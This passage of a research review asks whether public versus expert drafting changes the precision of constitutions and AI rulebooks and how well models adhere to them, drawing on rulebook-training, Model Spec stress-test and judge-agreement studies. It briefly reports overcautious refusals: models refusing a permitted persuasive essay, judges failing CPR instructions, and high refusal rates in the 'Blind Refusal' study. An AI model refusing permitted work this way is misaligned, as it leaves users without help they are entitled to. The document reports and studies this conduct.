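Drafters also copy from each other. The phrase "due process" appears in 67 of the constitutions in Ginsburg's database, including some from countries without the common law tradition that gave it a specific meaning. Readers in those countries may find the phrase vague, even though it looked like an established legal term to the drafters.

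Elites can also introduce aspirational language. Sethi describes how elites in Iraq, Rwanda and Afghanistan added aspirational rights to their constitutions in the early 2000s to deflect criticism. If leaders did this while consulting the public, a researcher might wrongly attribute the aspirational language to the public.

Participation might still make a text vaguer on average by changing its mix of topics. In both Iceland and Tunisia, proposals about rights were the most likely to succeed, and constitutions often state rights in general terms and leave courts to set the limits. Adding such rights lowers a text's average precision even if every other provision stays the same. To detect this, a researcher would need to compare public and expert wording on the same topic, then check separately whether the mix of topics differs.

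### Public and expert drafts in the same country

Iceland comes closest to a direct comparison, because experts and an elected council both wrote drafts for the same country at about the same time. A committee of seven experts had prepared two versions of a constitution by the time the council began work in 2011. The political theorist Hélène Landemore compared these with the council's text in a 2017 article on religious rights. She argued that the more inclusive process had produced a more liberal text, which is a claim about substance rather than precision.

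In 2013 the Venice Commission, a Council of Europe body that advises on constitutional law, criticised many provisions in a later version of the Icelandic draft as too vague and too broad. This is probably the best single example in favour of the alleged pattern.

This is still only one example, and it has several problems. The Commission did not score the experts' drafts by the same standard, so those drafts could have had similar faults. Lawyers and members of parliament had also worked on the council's text before the Commission reviewed it, and they may have added or removed some of the vagueness. Finally, the council had the experts' material when it started, so its text was not independent of theirs.

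The council also lacked drafting support, had a limited staff and finished in about four months. Public submissions changed only a small part of the draft, so the council's 25 members wrote most of the text. A similar council in another country, given a year and a team of legal drafters, might write a much more precise text. Comparing the experts' and the council's provisions topic by topic, using blind coding, would still be useful.

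Chile's two draft constitutions seem to contrast even more clearly. Nearly 80% of voters chose in October 2020 to replace the constitution, and an elected convention then involved the public at every stage. Sethi notes that observers praised the process almost until the end, when 62% of voters rejected the draft. The second attempt began with a commission of 24 experts appointed by Congress, and voters rejected the resulting text too, in December 2023. The convention's draft had 388 permanent articles, and the later one had 216.

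An elected council made extensive changes to the commission's draft, so comparing the two texts is not simply comparing the public's work with the experts'. Parties of the right held most of the seats on that council, whereas the left had dominated the convention. Political control therefore changed along with the process, and that could explain many of the differences in content. Comparing the number of articles doesn't help much either, because drafters can put the same material into many short articles or a few long ones.

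The commission's own draft, before the council amended it, is a better example of expert drafting. But parties in Congress chose the experts, who had to reach agreement across party lines. Comparing their draft with the convention's would therefore test the effect of cross-party negotiation as much as the effect of expertise.

### Consensus and drafting help

In *negotiated rulemaking*, an American government agency brings together representatives of the interests that a regulation will affect and asks them to agree on a text before the agency proposes it. The legal scholar Cary Coglianese argues that seeking consensus can make rules imprecise, much as He and colleagues observe of legislatures.

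Laura Langbein and Cornelius Kerwin replied with interviews of participants in negotiated and conventional rulemaking at the Environmental Protection Agency. Those who had negotiated rated both the process and the resulting rules more favourably. This is a reasonable answer to the charge that negotiation produces bad regulations in general, but a weaker one on precision, since a vague rule can please everyone who helped to write it and cause trouble only when someone has to apply it. To assess precision, coders would need to compare the texts of the rules.

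Both sides' evidence is about negotiators for companies, campaign groups and state governments, who often have lawyers, rather than about ordinary members of the public. Coglianese describes an effect of requiring consensus, and a panel of experts who had to agree unanimously could produce the same result. The Polis discussions that Dong and colleagues analysed suggest that a public vote without negotiation might not produce it.

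Citizens' assemblies often leave the final wording to specialists. In the French climate convention, 150 randomly chosen citizens made 149 proposals in 2020, and a committee of legal specialists helped turn their ideas into legal text. Judging the citizens by that text would also measure the lawyers' work. Where both the citizens' version and the legal version of a proposal exist, a researcher can compare them to see how much precision the lawyers added and whether they changed what the citizens meant.

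### Inclusion and compliance

The studies so far are about what constitutions contain. Schnelle, in a 2026 article in the *European Journal of Political Economy*, asks whether governments obey them, which is similar to asking whether an AI system follows its rulebook. He compares direct public participation in constitution-making with *cross-partisan inclusion*, meaning that rival parties take part in the process.

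Countries that include rival parties differ in other ways from countries that do not, so a simple comparison would be misleading. To reduce this problem, Schnelle estimates from background characteristics how likely each country was to adopt a given kind of process, and uses that estimate to make the groups more comparable. He also uses *entropy balancing*, which weights each case so that the groups match on measured characteristics. He finds that including rival parties has done the most to improve the implementation of rights, while public participation matters less than expected.

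Schnelle attributes the effect of inclusion to institutions of *horizontal control*, which allow one part of the state to check another. One example is a constitutional court that can overrule a president. These institutions then help citizens act together to defend the constitution. Ginsburg's account of written constitutions helps explain how. People are more willing to protest against a violation if they expect others to join them, and a text that clearly defines violations makes them more likely to expect this.

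If this explanation is right, the drafting process affects compliance largely by changing the constitution's content. Rival parties write checks on power into the text, and those checks make governments more likely to comply. Comparing two countries with identical constitutions, one drafted by all parties and the other by only the ruling party, would exclude the effect of content, just as a matched-content swap does for AI rules.

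The explanation is less certain than the main finding. The parties that agreed on a constitution may defend it because they helped to write it, and this would improve compliance even if the text were the same. A court also needs judges, money and politicians who accept its rulings, which the wording does not guarantee. To separate these explanations, a researcher would need data on the institutions as well as on the process and compliance.

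This result also appears to conflict with the analysis of 195 constitutions, in which participation predicted democratic provisions and inclusion did not. The two results could both be true if participation adds promises to a constitution, while inclusion adds the means of enforcing them or makes politicians more willing to keep them. But if inclusion has its effect through the text, it must be through provisions that a general count of democratic content misses.

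Two other works also find more benefit in inclusion. *Being There Is Half the Battle* (2019) reports that including a wide range of groups does more than public participation to raise a country's level of democracy after a new constitution takes effect. *Constitution Making and Liberal Democracy* argues that only cooperation among a plurality of elected representatives is likely to strengthen the liberal side of democracy, partly because their agreements set legal limits on power.

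This research supports the idea that the process of writing rules can affect compliance by changing what the rules say. It offers much less support for the claim that *public* participation does so, because the effect comes from bringing organised rivals into the negotiation. An AI developer could do the same by asking competing companies, civil liberties groups and regulators to agree on a rulebook, without consulting the general public.

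### Why countries choose participation

The most consistent difference across these studies is that rules written with public participation tend to contain more provisions on rights and on the public's own role in government. The evidence on vagueness and contradiction is mainly conflicting predictions and individual cases such as Iceland, so it does not show that participation reliably makes rules vaguer.

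Even the difference in substance may have another cause, because governments do not decide at random whether to consult the public. *Elite Fractures, Public Capture* examines 300 constitution-making processes between 1974 and 2021 to explain why leaders consulted the public. In democracies, newcomers and factional majorities used consultation to legitimise a break with the existing order. People who want such a break would probably write an ambitious constitution even without consulting the public. In autocracies, established governing coalitions used consultation to preserve power-sharing arrangements that already suited them, so it might accompany little change. Consultation could therefore appear to have opposite effects in democracies and autocracies even if it had no effect in either.

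Elkins and colleagues raise a similar concern about their own results. A country with a strong democratic culture may both hold a referendum on its constitution and choose a constitution that provides for many referendums. Holding the referendum would then predict those provisions without causing them.

Leaving out failed drafts creates a further bias. Over half of constitution-making processes never produce a ratified constitution, according to Sethi, so a database of adopted constitutions omits their drafts, including Iceland's 2011 text and both of Chile's recent ones. If voters and parliaments are more likely to reject vague or overambitious texts, the constitutions that survive will make participatory drafting look more precise than it usually is. Researchers should therefore collect the drafts from each process, including unadopted ones.

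An AI developer might also consult the public on a subject because it expects controversy, and precise rules are harder to write for controversial subjects. Comparing its rules on political speech, written with the public, to its in-house rules on computer code would then make participation look like a cause of vagueness. The developer could solve this fairly easily by randomly assigning topics to the two processes, which no country can do with its constitution.

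Assigning topics at random would not equalise drafting help, which ranged from a few staff in Iceland to a committee of lawyers at the French convention. A developer could vary the editing separately by sending some public rules and some expert rules to the same editors and using the rest in training unedited.

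## Testing whether differences in the text change adherence

A drafting process can affect adherence through the text only if models behave differently when the text differs. Researchers can test this by training models on different rules and comparing how they behave, without involving the public or a panel of experts. But most of the relevant experiments either measure how consistently judges apply a text, or keep the text fixed and look for cases where models break it.

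### Training on different principles

Kundu and colleagues (2023) made an early comparison of general and specific principles. According to a summary in *C3AI* (Kyrychenko, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), a few general principles about the good of humanity produced a relatively harmless assistant, while specific principles gave finer control over its behaviour. If that is right, a study that measures only harmlessness could miss most of the disadvantage of vague rules.

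To study the effect of phrasing, Kyrychenko and colleagues took 185 principles from AI research, public contributions and psychology, and gave them one at a time to a small language model, Llama-3-8B. The model used each principle to choose between two answers in 1,800 conversations, and the researchers checked whether people had preferred the same answer. Positively worded principles, such as choosing the most reliable response, matched people's choices more often than negatively worded ones, with an odds ratio of 1.27. The difference is modest; if negative principles matched people's choices 55% of the time, positive ones would match them about 61% of the time.

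The pattern seemed to reverse after training. The researchers fine-tuned a model on the 58 principles in Anthropic's 2023 list and compared its answers to 300 requests with those of a baseline model. For each principle, a separate model judged which answer fit the principle better. The fine-tuned model won 63% of comparisons on avoiding aggression and 62% on caution about medical advice, but only 26% on friendliness and 25% on putting humanity first. Eight of the ten principles with the highest win rates were negatively worded, while eight of the ten with the lowest were positively worded.

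This could mean that a list like the public's from 2023, which leaned towards positive wording, is harder for a model to follow. But the researchers compared different principles rather than two wordings of the same one, so the subject changed along with the phrasing. For example, four of the eight negatively worded principles near the top are about offending people from other cultures. The training and test conversations also came from a dataset about avoiding harm, and a model that learns to decline harmful requests will probably seem less friendly. The principle with the lowest win rate, on ethical sensitivity, was also negatively worded.

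Across all 58 principles used to train it, the model did slightly worse than the baseline, winning only 45.5% of comparisons. This shows that putting a principle in the training text doesn't guarantee better adherence to it. However, a low win rate doesn't necessarily mean that a model breaks a principle, because the baseline may already follow it well.

In the same study, Kyrychenko and colleagues more directly tested the effect of changing the text. They used a statistical method to find principles that tended to select the same answers, removed the redundant ones, and trained a second model on the remaining 15 with the same data and training method. This model won 45.9% of comparisons with the baseline, almost the same as the model trained on all 58 principles. It resisted attempts to bypass its safety training more often (68% against 58%) and did about as well at refusing harmful requests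 (69% against 70%).

Removing three-quarters of the principles therefore had little effect on average adherence, which suggests that a visible difference between two rulebooks may not matter. The result is weaker evidence about vagueness, because the researchers selected principles based on redundancy rather than precision and trained only one small model on each list.

### Conflicts and gaps in the Model Spec

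Researchers can also look for faults in a rulebook by finding requests that models trained on it handle differently. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) generated more than 410,000 requests that force a choice between two values. In one, a user about to address a company's board wants a paragraph promising, without caveats, that moving to the cloud will halve IT costs. The model has to weigh doing what the user asks against serving the business well.

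Twelve models answered the requests. For each request, another model wrote a scale from 0 (strongly opposing a value) to 6 (strongly favouring it) and scored the twelve answers on it. The researchers used the standard deviation of the scores to identify requests where the models' answers differed widely. They then asked three judge models whether answers from five OpenAI models complied with OpenAI's Model Spec.

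All five models failed on 1.1% of randomly chosen requests and on 5.1% of those on which the OpenAI models diverged. The share on which all five failed rose with the degree of divergence, from 0.7% in the low range to 9.7% in the high range.

Reading these cases, Zhang and colleagues found parts of the Spec that conflict with each other. When a user asked for information that could be dangerous but also had legitimate research uses, refusing went against the principle of assuming good intentions, and answering went against the safety rules. People suspect public drafting of producing this kind of contradiction, but OpenAI's own staff wrote the Spec.

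Zhang and colleagues did not vary the text, so their results don't show that the contradictions caused the failures. A difficult request could make the models disagree and also lead all of them to break a clear rule. To test this, OpenAI would have to resolve a conflict in the text, train again and see whether the failures became less common.

One of their examples suggests that even clear text can have little effect. All five models refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good. The researchers thought the refusals broke the Spec's rules on presenting any point of view, and pointed to a similar worked example in the Spec, where the model should write a tobacco company's business plan without moralising. Their judgement is debatable, because other parts of the Spec require factual accuracy. If they are right, all five models departed from a close precedent in the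 text.

The effect of a contradiction on a model also depends on who labels the training data. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues, 2025) uses the term *alignment discretion* for the freedom that annotators, whether people or models, have in deciding which answer is better. Suppose a user says they are tired and can't sleep, and the principles are to be accurate, refer people to experts and reduce anxiety. One annotator might put accuracy first and prefer an answer that lists depression, diabetes and a brain tumour as possible causes, while another might put reducing anxiety first and prefer an answer that tells the user to relax.

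In two widely used safety datasets, Buyl and colleagues found that annotators had a lot of this discretion and often used it arbitrarily. Reward models, which score answers during training, could closely reproduce the annotators' priorities, but a chatbot trained with such a reward model did not necessarily end up with the same priorities. Two developers could therefore train on the same contradictory rulebook and get models that break different rules. An experiment with a single set of annotators would measure the effect of the contradiction only under those annotators' priorities.

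### Detailed definitions and consistent labels

The clearest evidence that wording matters comes from models acting as judges. In the Cisco experiments described earlier, Berlin and Swanda also asked models to label real ChatGPT conversations twice, first using a paragraph that defined a type of harm and then using a long document with exceptions and worked examples. Agreement improved most when GPT-5.4 Mini and Claude Opus 4.6 judged whether a conversation showed an intent to harass someone. They disagreed on 22.9 conversations per 1,000 with the paragraph and 0.4 per 1,000 with the long document.

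Gains were smaller in other categories, such as hate speech, where the short definition already settled most cases. Disagreement between GPT-5.4 and Opus there fell from 2.7 conversations per 1,000 to 0.4. The model's ability also mattered, since a less capable model may not be able to use the extra precision. GPT-5.4 Nano, a smaller model, still disagreed with Opus about harassment in 5.9 conversations per 1,000 when both used the long document, often because it reacted to harmful keywords without applying the exceptions.

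Part of the improvement probably comes from a change in what counts as harassment. The long document excludes hostility towards the AI system and fiction with no real target. If one model labels 3 conversations per 1,000 as harassment and another labels 2, they can disagree on at most 5 per 1,000. A definition that excludes more conversations can therefore reduce disagreement because both models answer "no" almost every time. Berlin and Swanda also report that targeted edits raised the harassment document's F1 score, a measure of labelling accuracy, from 0.47 to 0.65, so accuracy improved as well as consistency.

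More detail also created new conflicts. In many of the remaining disagreements, the models cited different provisions, all of them real. In more than 20 cases, a rule about the presence of slurs conflicted with an exception for educational material. Making a text less vague can therefore make it more contradictory, and a study that measured only vagueness or only contradiction could misjudge a change in the text.

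### Small edits to five rules

He and colleagues tested whether much smaller edits could have a similar effect. They started with the five rules that had the highest interpretive entropy when one judge model followed 12 different reading instructions. An entropy of 0 means that all 12 readings agreed. A second, smaller model proposed revisions, and the researchers measured each version's entropy in the same way.

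In the more successful method, they trained the smaller model by reinforcement learning, using this reward:

reward = 0.8 × (1 − average entropy) + 0.2 × (1 − edit distance)

Edit distance measures how much of the wording has changed, on a scale from 0 to 1. A revision scored well if it made the readings agree and kept most of the original text. The table shows the best revisions, tested on 5,000 conversations that the researchers had not used to develop them.

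| Original rule: a response must... | Revised rule: a response must... | Entropy before | Entropy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| discourage and oppose torture, slavery and cruelty | not promote or condone them | 0.265 | 0.027 |
| respect everyone's privacy, property and related rights | not infringe upon them | 0.345 | 0.096 |
| respect freedom of thought, expression and religion | not contain content that violates it | 0.317 | 0.051 |
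| minimize overall threats to humanity | prioritize actions that reduce global risks and harm to humanity | 0.413 | 0.033 |
| minimize long-term risks for humanity | prioritize actions that reduce long-term risks to humanity | 0.337 | 0.016 |

Seven people checked whether each revision had substantially changed the rule's meaning, and most thought the five revisions in the table had not. The other method, in which the researchers simply prompted the smaller model for revisions, failed this check. One of its attempts turned the rule about long-term risks into a requirement to include an "original, sustainable, and safety-promoting song or rhyme". Judges can easily agree on whether a response contains a song, so this revision would have scored well on entropy alone.

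Even the approved edits may have changed more than the human check suggests. The first three replace a duty to support something with a ban on opposing it. As with the equality rule, judges could disagree about whether computer code satisfies the original rule on torture, but code clearly satisfies the revised rule because it doesn't promote torture. The revision removes the disagreement by making almost every ordinary response compliant. He and colleagues acknowledge that requiring opposition is different from forbidding support.

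The last two revisions are harder to explain, because prioritising actions that reduce global risks sounds no clearer than minimising threats. Entropy falls towards zero when the readings agree, whether they find that nearly every response complies or that nearly none does. The rule has become consistent but useless if the readings agree that help with a spreadsheet fails because it does nothing about global risks.

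Judges can agree perfectly that a model breaks a rule every time, so their agreement doesn't measure adherence. He and colleagues collected verdicts on existing ChatGPT conversations and did not train a chatbot on the revised rules, so their experiment shows that wording affects judgments but doesn't test whether it affects a model's behaviour. They also caution that a consistent rule may not be the one its writers intended.

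Agreement between judges could still plausibly affect a model's adherence score. Suppose one judge labels the training data and another scores the finished model, and they give the same verdict on only 70% of its answers because the rule is vague. A model that satisfied the first judge every time would score 70% with the second. A clearer rule would raise that score by making the judges agree more often. But the higher score would be evidence of better adherence only if the second judge applied the same standard to both versions of the rule.

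### When the yardstick changes with the text

Researchers normally score adherence against the rulebook, so changing the text also changes the standard, and a vague rulebook may be easier to satisfy. The earlier invented example avoided this problem by assuming equally strict judges, but a real study has to deal with it.

*SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored models against their own developers' documents. A test-writing model produced prompts for each rule, the developer's model answered them, and the same model then judged whether the answer complied. Anthropic's models scored 81.6% on Anthropic's 2023 principles, OpenAI's scored 75.9% on the Model Spec, and Google's scored 64% on rules for Sparrow, a research chatbot from 2022. The scores help check developers' claims, but the 6-point gap between Anthropic and OpenAI could come from the models, the rules or the judges,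 so it doesn't show which company's drafting leads to better behaviour.

Precise rules can also lower the scores of helpful responses. The Model Spec's rule about preventing imminent harm required the model to give a disclaimer and generic advice without detailing what the advice was for. Most models scored badly on it. In one case, the judges failed every selected model for explaining how to perform CPR, even though the explanation could have saved someone's life. Ahmed and colleagues concluded that the judges had followed the rule's narrow wording instead of its purpose.

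Whether vagueness raises or lowers a score also depends on how judges treat unclear cases. A judge who must answer yes or no might pass an answer when unsure. Zhang and colleagues let judges answer "ambiguous" and counted this as a failure, so an unclear rule could lower the score. The results also depended on how many judges it took to fail an answer. Among the requests that divided the models most, all five OpenAI models failed on 9.7% when the majority of judges decided, but on 49.4% when one judge's objection was enough. This change affected the failure rate more than many differences between rulebooks are likely to.

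A hypothetical example shows how the ranking can reverse. Two teams train identical copies of a model, one on a precise rule about medical emergencies and the other on a vague one. The precise rule is "If a user describes signs of a heart attack, tell them in the first sentence to call an ambulance." The vague rule is "Show concern for the user's health." Each model answers the same 100 messages from people describing signs of a heart attack.

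Of 100 answers from the model trained on the precise rule, 80 mention an ambulance in the first sentence, 15 mention one later, and 5 leave it out. For the model trained on the vague rule, the counts are 30, 25 and 45. Nearly all the answers from both models express concern.

| | Score on the precise rule | Score on the vague rule | Tells the user to call an ambulance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model trained on the precise rule | 80% | 96% | 95% |
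| Model trained on the vague rule | 30% | 95% | 55% |

If each model is scored only on its own rule, the model with the vague rule scores higher, 95% to 80%. But it advises calling an ambulance, the behaviour that matters most in an emergency, only 55% of the time, compared with 95% for the other model. If a public process had produced the vague rule, scoring each model on its own rule would make public participation appear to improve adherence, even though fewer people would be told to call an ambulance.

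The table also shows how much of the 15-point lead comes from the change of standard. Let S(i, j) be the score of the model trained on rule i when judged by rule j, with p for the precise rule and v for the vague one. Then:

S(v, v) − S(p, p) = [S(v, v) − S(p, v)] + [S(p, v) − S(p, p)]

15 = −1 + 16

The first bracket compares the two models by the vague rule, and the second compares the two rules using the same model's answers. The whole lead comes from the easier standard. Reversing the order of the changes gives −50 + 65, because the models' scores differ much more under the precise rule. As with direct and indirect effects, there is no single correct way to divide the total, but in either order, changing the training rule lowers the behaviour score and changing the standard more than offsets the drop.

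The result also depends on the judge. A judge who thought real concern required mentioning an ambulance would give the model trained on the vague rule 55%, and that model would lose even on the rule it was trained on. He and colleagues found that telling a judge model to read a rule narrowly or broadly could reverse its verdict on the same response. The judge's instructions are therefore part of the standard, and a researcher has to keep them the same for both texts.

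### A shared test, cross-scoring and the authors' intentions

A researcher can keep the standard fixed by giving both models a *common behavioural test*, a set of requests and criteria that doesn't depend on either rulebook. Kyrychenko and colleagues did this with safety benchmarks that measured refusals of harmful requests and excessive refusals of harmless ones. The second measure is needed because a model that refused everything would score perfectly on the first.

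It is difficult to choose which behaviours to test. The test in the ambulance example closely resembles the precise rule, so it favours the model trained on that rule. A test written by a developer's staff would probably favour the staff's rules in the same way. The people who wrote the two texts could instead agree on the criteria before anyone sees the models' answers. But a common test still measures behaviour against its own criteria, and a model can do badly on it while following its own rulebook exactly. If the public wants a chatbot to stay neutral on a question and the experts want it to give an answer, no single criterion will measure both models' adherence fairly.

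*Cross-scoring* still measures adherence, but it judges each model on both texts, as in the first two columns of the table. Each column applies one standard to both models, so a model can't rank higher just because its own rule was easier. In the example, the model trained on the precise rule scores higher in both columns, by 50 points and by 1. If each model had scored higher on its own text, that would show that both had learned their rules and that the rules required different things. Neither result would show that one model was more obedient in general.

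Ahmed and colleagues scored models from six developers against all three documents. Anthropic's models complied better with OpenAI's Spec overall than OpenAI's own models did, despite doing poorly on the Spec's rule that refusals should usually be a single sentence. The companies' models differ in far more than their rulebooks, so this result doesn't show that Anthropic's principles are better training material for following the Spec. A comparison of drafting processes would need to start from the same model and use the same training method for each text.

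Cross-scoring works less well when a rule is too vague to separate good answers from bad ones. Readers can learn almost nothing about two models from a 1-point difference on "show concern". Zhang and colleagues give a real case in which a user in danger asked how to build a weapon for self-defence. All the OpenAI models refused, and the judges passed all of them, although only some suggested safer ways to stay protected. The problem is even bigger when a rulebook has no rule on a subject, because every answer on that subject complies. The test requests should also come from both texts, or the study will cover only the subjects that one group of authors thought of.

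The third remedy is to score answers against what each rule's writers meant. Before training, a researcher shows the writers a range of possible answers and asks which ones their rule should allow. Suppose the vague rule's writers say that any answer that doesn't mention an ambulance should fail, and the precise rule's writers say that mentioning it in the second sentence is fine. The model trained on the vague rule then scores 55%, and the model trained on the precise rule scores 95%. Comparing these scores with each model's score on its own rule also reveals two drafting problems. Under the vague wording, 40 answers in 100 passed that its writers would have rejected, and under the precise wording, 15 in 100 failed that its writers would have accepted.

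This approach would probably have corrected the CPR result, since OpenAI is very unlikely to have wanted its models to withhold CPR instructions in an emergency. However, it changes what the study measures, because a low score could mean either that the model ignored a clear rule or that it followed a badly written one. Someone choosing a drafting process may care about both, but a researcher testing whether vague wording reduces adherence needs to report the two cases separately.

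Intentions are also harder to establish for a large group than for a small drafting team. If 1,000 people approved "show concern for the user's health" because each had something different in mind, there is no single intention to score the answers against. The researcher can ask a sample of them to judge the same answers individually and report the split. An 85–15 split on an answer gives a usable standard for scoring it. A 50–50 split means that people approved the same wording while disagreeing about what it required, so neither verdict represents what the group meant.

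## Holding the text fixed, and when that stops making sense

In a matched-content swap, both processes end up with the same text, so researchers can score both models by the same standard and no fingerprint can affect the result. Researchers can build one by relabelling a single text, comparing only the rules that both processes produced, or rewriting one side's rules to match the other's. Each method leaves out a different part of what a public process does.

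### Three ways to match the content

The easiest way to hold the text fixed is to change only its label. A researcher gives two copies of a model the same rulebook, telling one that a citizens' assembly wrote it and the other that the company's staff did. At least one of the labels is false, and the experiment varies only what the model reads about who wrote the rules. Nobody has to hold an assembly, so the experiment misses any effect of holding one.

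A researcher can run both processes and keep only the rules that both produced. Each rule can then be truthfully labelled as coming from either process, but the method covers fewer rules. Roughly half of the concepts in the public's and Anthropic's 2023 lists overlapped, and the shared concepts were often worded differently. One close match, on human rights and equal treatment, exists because the organisers had put Anthropic's wording to the public vote.

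Shared rules are also an unusual sample. A rule that both a company's staff and a public panel propose is probably uncontroversial and easy to state, so results from shared rules may not apply to contested topics, where the two processes are most likely to differ. The other rules in each rulebook can also affect the scores. If a researcher trains each model on a complete rulebook and scores only the shared rules, a shared rule about privacy might conflict with a demand for total openness in one rulebook and with nothing in the other.

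Rewriting works for any topic that both rulebooks cover. An editor changes one side's rules until they match the other's in length, format and precision. The public's rule "Show concern for the user's health" doesn't settle whether an answer must mention an ambulance, so an editor who adds that requirement is deciding something for the public. Making the experts' rule equally vague instead removes a decision they made, and may produce a text that nobody wanted. A common template treats both sides equally but can erase details, as it did when "immediately" disappeared from the public's rule about an AI identifying itself.

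### What can still differ

In a strict run of Constitutional AI, who wrote the text cannot affect the model if the text, data and settings are the same. Two such runs will produce identical models if they also use the same random seed (the number that determines which principle the software draws for each prompt) and the hardware repeats its calculations exactly.

Models trained with different seeds will differ by chance, and in a small study this difference could look like an effect of authorship. Suppose adherence varies between training runs with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. The gap between two single runs then has a standard deviation of 1.5 × √2 ≈ 2.1 points, so two models trained on the same text would differ by more than 2 points about a third of the time. With ten runs for each label, the averages would differ by that much only about 0.3% of the time.

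When the text is fixed, authorship can affect the model or the score only through something other than the text. The main candidates are a statement of authorship shown to the model, a record of the discussion that helps someone interpret the rules, and the behaviour of people who know who wrote the rules.

Records of a discussion can change how someone applies a rule. A developer could give an assembly's transcript to whoever labels the training data, much as judges consult the record behind an unclear statute. Suppose the rule is to show concern for the user's health, and the transcript shows that members discussed heart attacks and agreed a chatbot should mention an ambulance. The labels would then become stricter, even though the rule's wording had not changed.

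Whether this counts as holding the text fixed depends on what the researcher includes in the text. If the text is everything the model or annotator reads, it includes the transcript, so the two conditions have different texts. If the text is only the rulebook, the transcript is one of the routes the swap leaves open.

Experts leave records too, such as memos and comments on drafts. A researcher who supplied only the public's transcript would be testing whether having any record helps, rather than whether a record from the public does. A fairer test would provide records of similar length and detail from both processes.

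Graders can change a model's score even when the model stays the same. *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct* (2026) cites earlier findings that majority votes and source labels shift the verdicts of language models used as judges. A grader told that 1,000 citizens approved a rule might therefore pass more or fewer answers. Hiding the rule's authorship from graders prevents this.

Hiding the public's role in writing the rules from the staff who train and revise the model could remove a real benefit of participation, which is the extra care staff take when they know about it. A study of that benefit should tell the training staff, but not the graders, that the public took part.

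### How models respond to a stated author

The closest experiments with language models attach labels to advice, answers or opinions. Rules are different because a developer instructs the model to follow them, so the results are only a rough guide to the effect of labelling a rulebook.

In *When Expert Disagreement Hurts*, Tang and Lin (2026) tested whether a model gives more weight to an argument when it comes from an expert. A model answered a yes-or-no question about medicine, science or law using an excerpt that contained the evidence. It was then told that another assistant disagreed. In the best-controlled version, the other assistant always gave the same two-sentence argument, and the prompts differed only in whether they described that assistant as a specialist.

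The specialist label increased the share of answers that contradicted the model's original answer by 4.4 to 5.6 percentage points in three models, including GPT-4o-mini and Claude Sonnet 4. In four newer models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Opus 4.8, the increases were 1.2 to 2.4 points. None of these four increases was statistically significant individually, but together they averaged 2.0 points (95% confidence interval 0.7 to 3.3). Labels may therefore affect newer models less, although Tang and Lin tested the two groups separately.

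Deference rose while accuracy fell by about 3 to 5 points in the three older models, although the drop in accuracy was clear only for GPT-4o-mini. A label on a rulebook could similarly make a model follow a rule more often in cases where the people who wrote it would have wanted an exception.

The direction of the effect also varied. In a larger test, where the other assistant gave no argument, Gemini 2.0 Flash changed its answer less often when the disagreement came from a specialist. For Claude Sonnet 4, the specialist label raised the rate of changed answers by 2.6 points across all questions but lowered it by 2.5 points when Tang and Lin excluded legal questions. The prompts in this test also differed slightly in length and filler, so the label's effect is harder to isolate. Still, the results are a reason to test a label on several models and topics before drawing a general conclusion.

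Labelling a text "written by the public" might influence a model less than labelling it "written by a specialist". In *Who Do LLMs Trust?* (2026), Bajaj and Tiganj told four models how up to nine friends, experts or other language models had answered a question. The stated answers were right half the time, whatever the source. When nine sources all gave the wrong answer to a moral question, the models followed experts 64% of the time and other language models 39%. Friends had about as much influence as other language models.

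Friends are the closest to ordinary members of the public in these experiments, though they differ from a citizens' assembly. If the result applied to rulebooks, crediting the public could reduce adherence compared with crediting experts. But larger groups had more influence, and a public process can have hundreds or thousands of participants. A test for AI rules should therefore use a realistic label that includes how many people took part.

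Which public the label names may also matter. In *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models* (2025), Germani and Spitale asked four models how far they agreed with 4,800 statements on social and political topics, under ten descriptions of the source. All four agreed less when the same statements supposedly came from "a person from China". The drop was largest for DeepSeek Reasoner, a Chinese model, at 6 percentage points overall and 24 points on international relations. A developer that consulted people in several countries could therefore get different results depending on which countries it named.

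Some evidence also suggests that models follow rules largely regardless of who made them. In *Blind Refusal*, Pattison, Manuali and Lazar (2026) wrote requests for help breaking rules that were unjust or absurd, came from an illegitimate authority, or deserved an exception in the user's case. Across 18 model versions from seven families, the refusal rate was 75.4%. The refusals often included a discussion of the reasons against the rule.

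The rules varied along with the authorities behind them, so this was not a matched-content swap. The rules also applied to the users, not to the models. But researchers could create such a swap by attributing the same curfew to an elected council in one version and to a group that had seized power in another. If the refusal rate stayed the same, a label crediting the public would probably have little effect either, at least on rules of that kind.

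### Experiments with people

People may comply more with a rule when they had a say in it. Pranab Bardhan found that farmers are less likely to break irrigation rules they wrote themselves. But villages that let farmers write the rules may be more cooperative to begin with, and the farmers may write rules that are easier to follow. Dal Bó, Foster and Putterman (2010), in *Institutions and Behavior*, designed an experiment that separates the effect of choosing a rule from the effects of the rule itself and of the kind of people who choose it.

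They put 276 students into groups of four to play a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting but both do better if they cooperate. Two players earned 50 points each if both cooperated and 40 each if neither did. If only one defected, the defector earned 60 and the cooperator earned 10. After ten rounds, each group voted on whether to impose a fine that would reduce the 60 to 48, so that a player who expected the other to cooperate would do better by cooperating too.

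The computer then decided at random whether to count a group's votes. If it did not count them, it chose at random whether to impose the fine. Players learned whether the fine applied and whether the vote or the computer had decided. The table shows how many players cooperated in the next round when the fine applied.

| | The group's vote decided | The computer decided |
|---|---|---|
| Players who voted for the fine | 82% | 58% |
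| Players who voted against it | 41% | 42% |
| All players | 72% | 50% |

The bottom row overstates the effect of democracy, because groups that vote for the fine contain more people who wanted it. If supporters had been as common in the groups where the computer imposed the fine as in those that voted for it, cooperation in the computer's groups would have been about 54%. The different mix of players accounts for about 4 of the 22 points. Comparing players who voted the same way removes this problem, and supporters still cooperated 24 points more when the vote, rather than the computer, had imposed the fine.

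This process effect has a clear meaning with the content held fixed, because the fine was the same, the players knew how it had come about, and chance determined whether their votes counted. But there was more than one such effect, depending on the rule and the person. For players who had voted against the fine, the process initially made no difference. When there was no fine, its supporters cooperated about 24% of the time whether the vote or the computer had decided. The benefit of public authorship similarly varied with the wording in the invented example.

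Later work gives mixed evidence on how widely the effect applies. *The Democracy Effect* (Dal Bó, Foster and Kamei) confirmed it in the original data using another method, but found no effect in a task where people's pay didn't depend on anyone else's effort. *Free riding democracy and sacrifice in the workplace* (Kamei, 2023) also notes that democracy by itself may have only weak effects when people do real work. In contrast, *Disincentives from Redistribution* (Sausgruber, Sonntag and Tyran) found that taxing and redistributing earnings discouraged work much less when people had voted for it.

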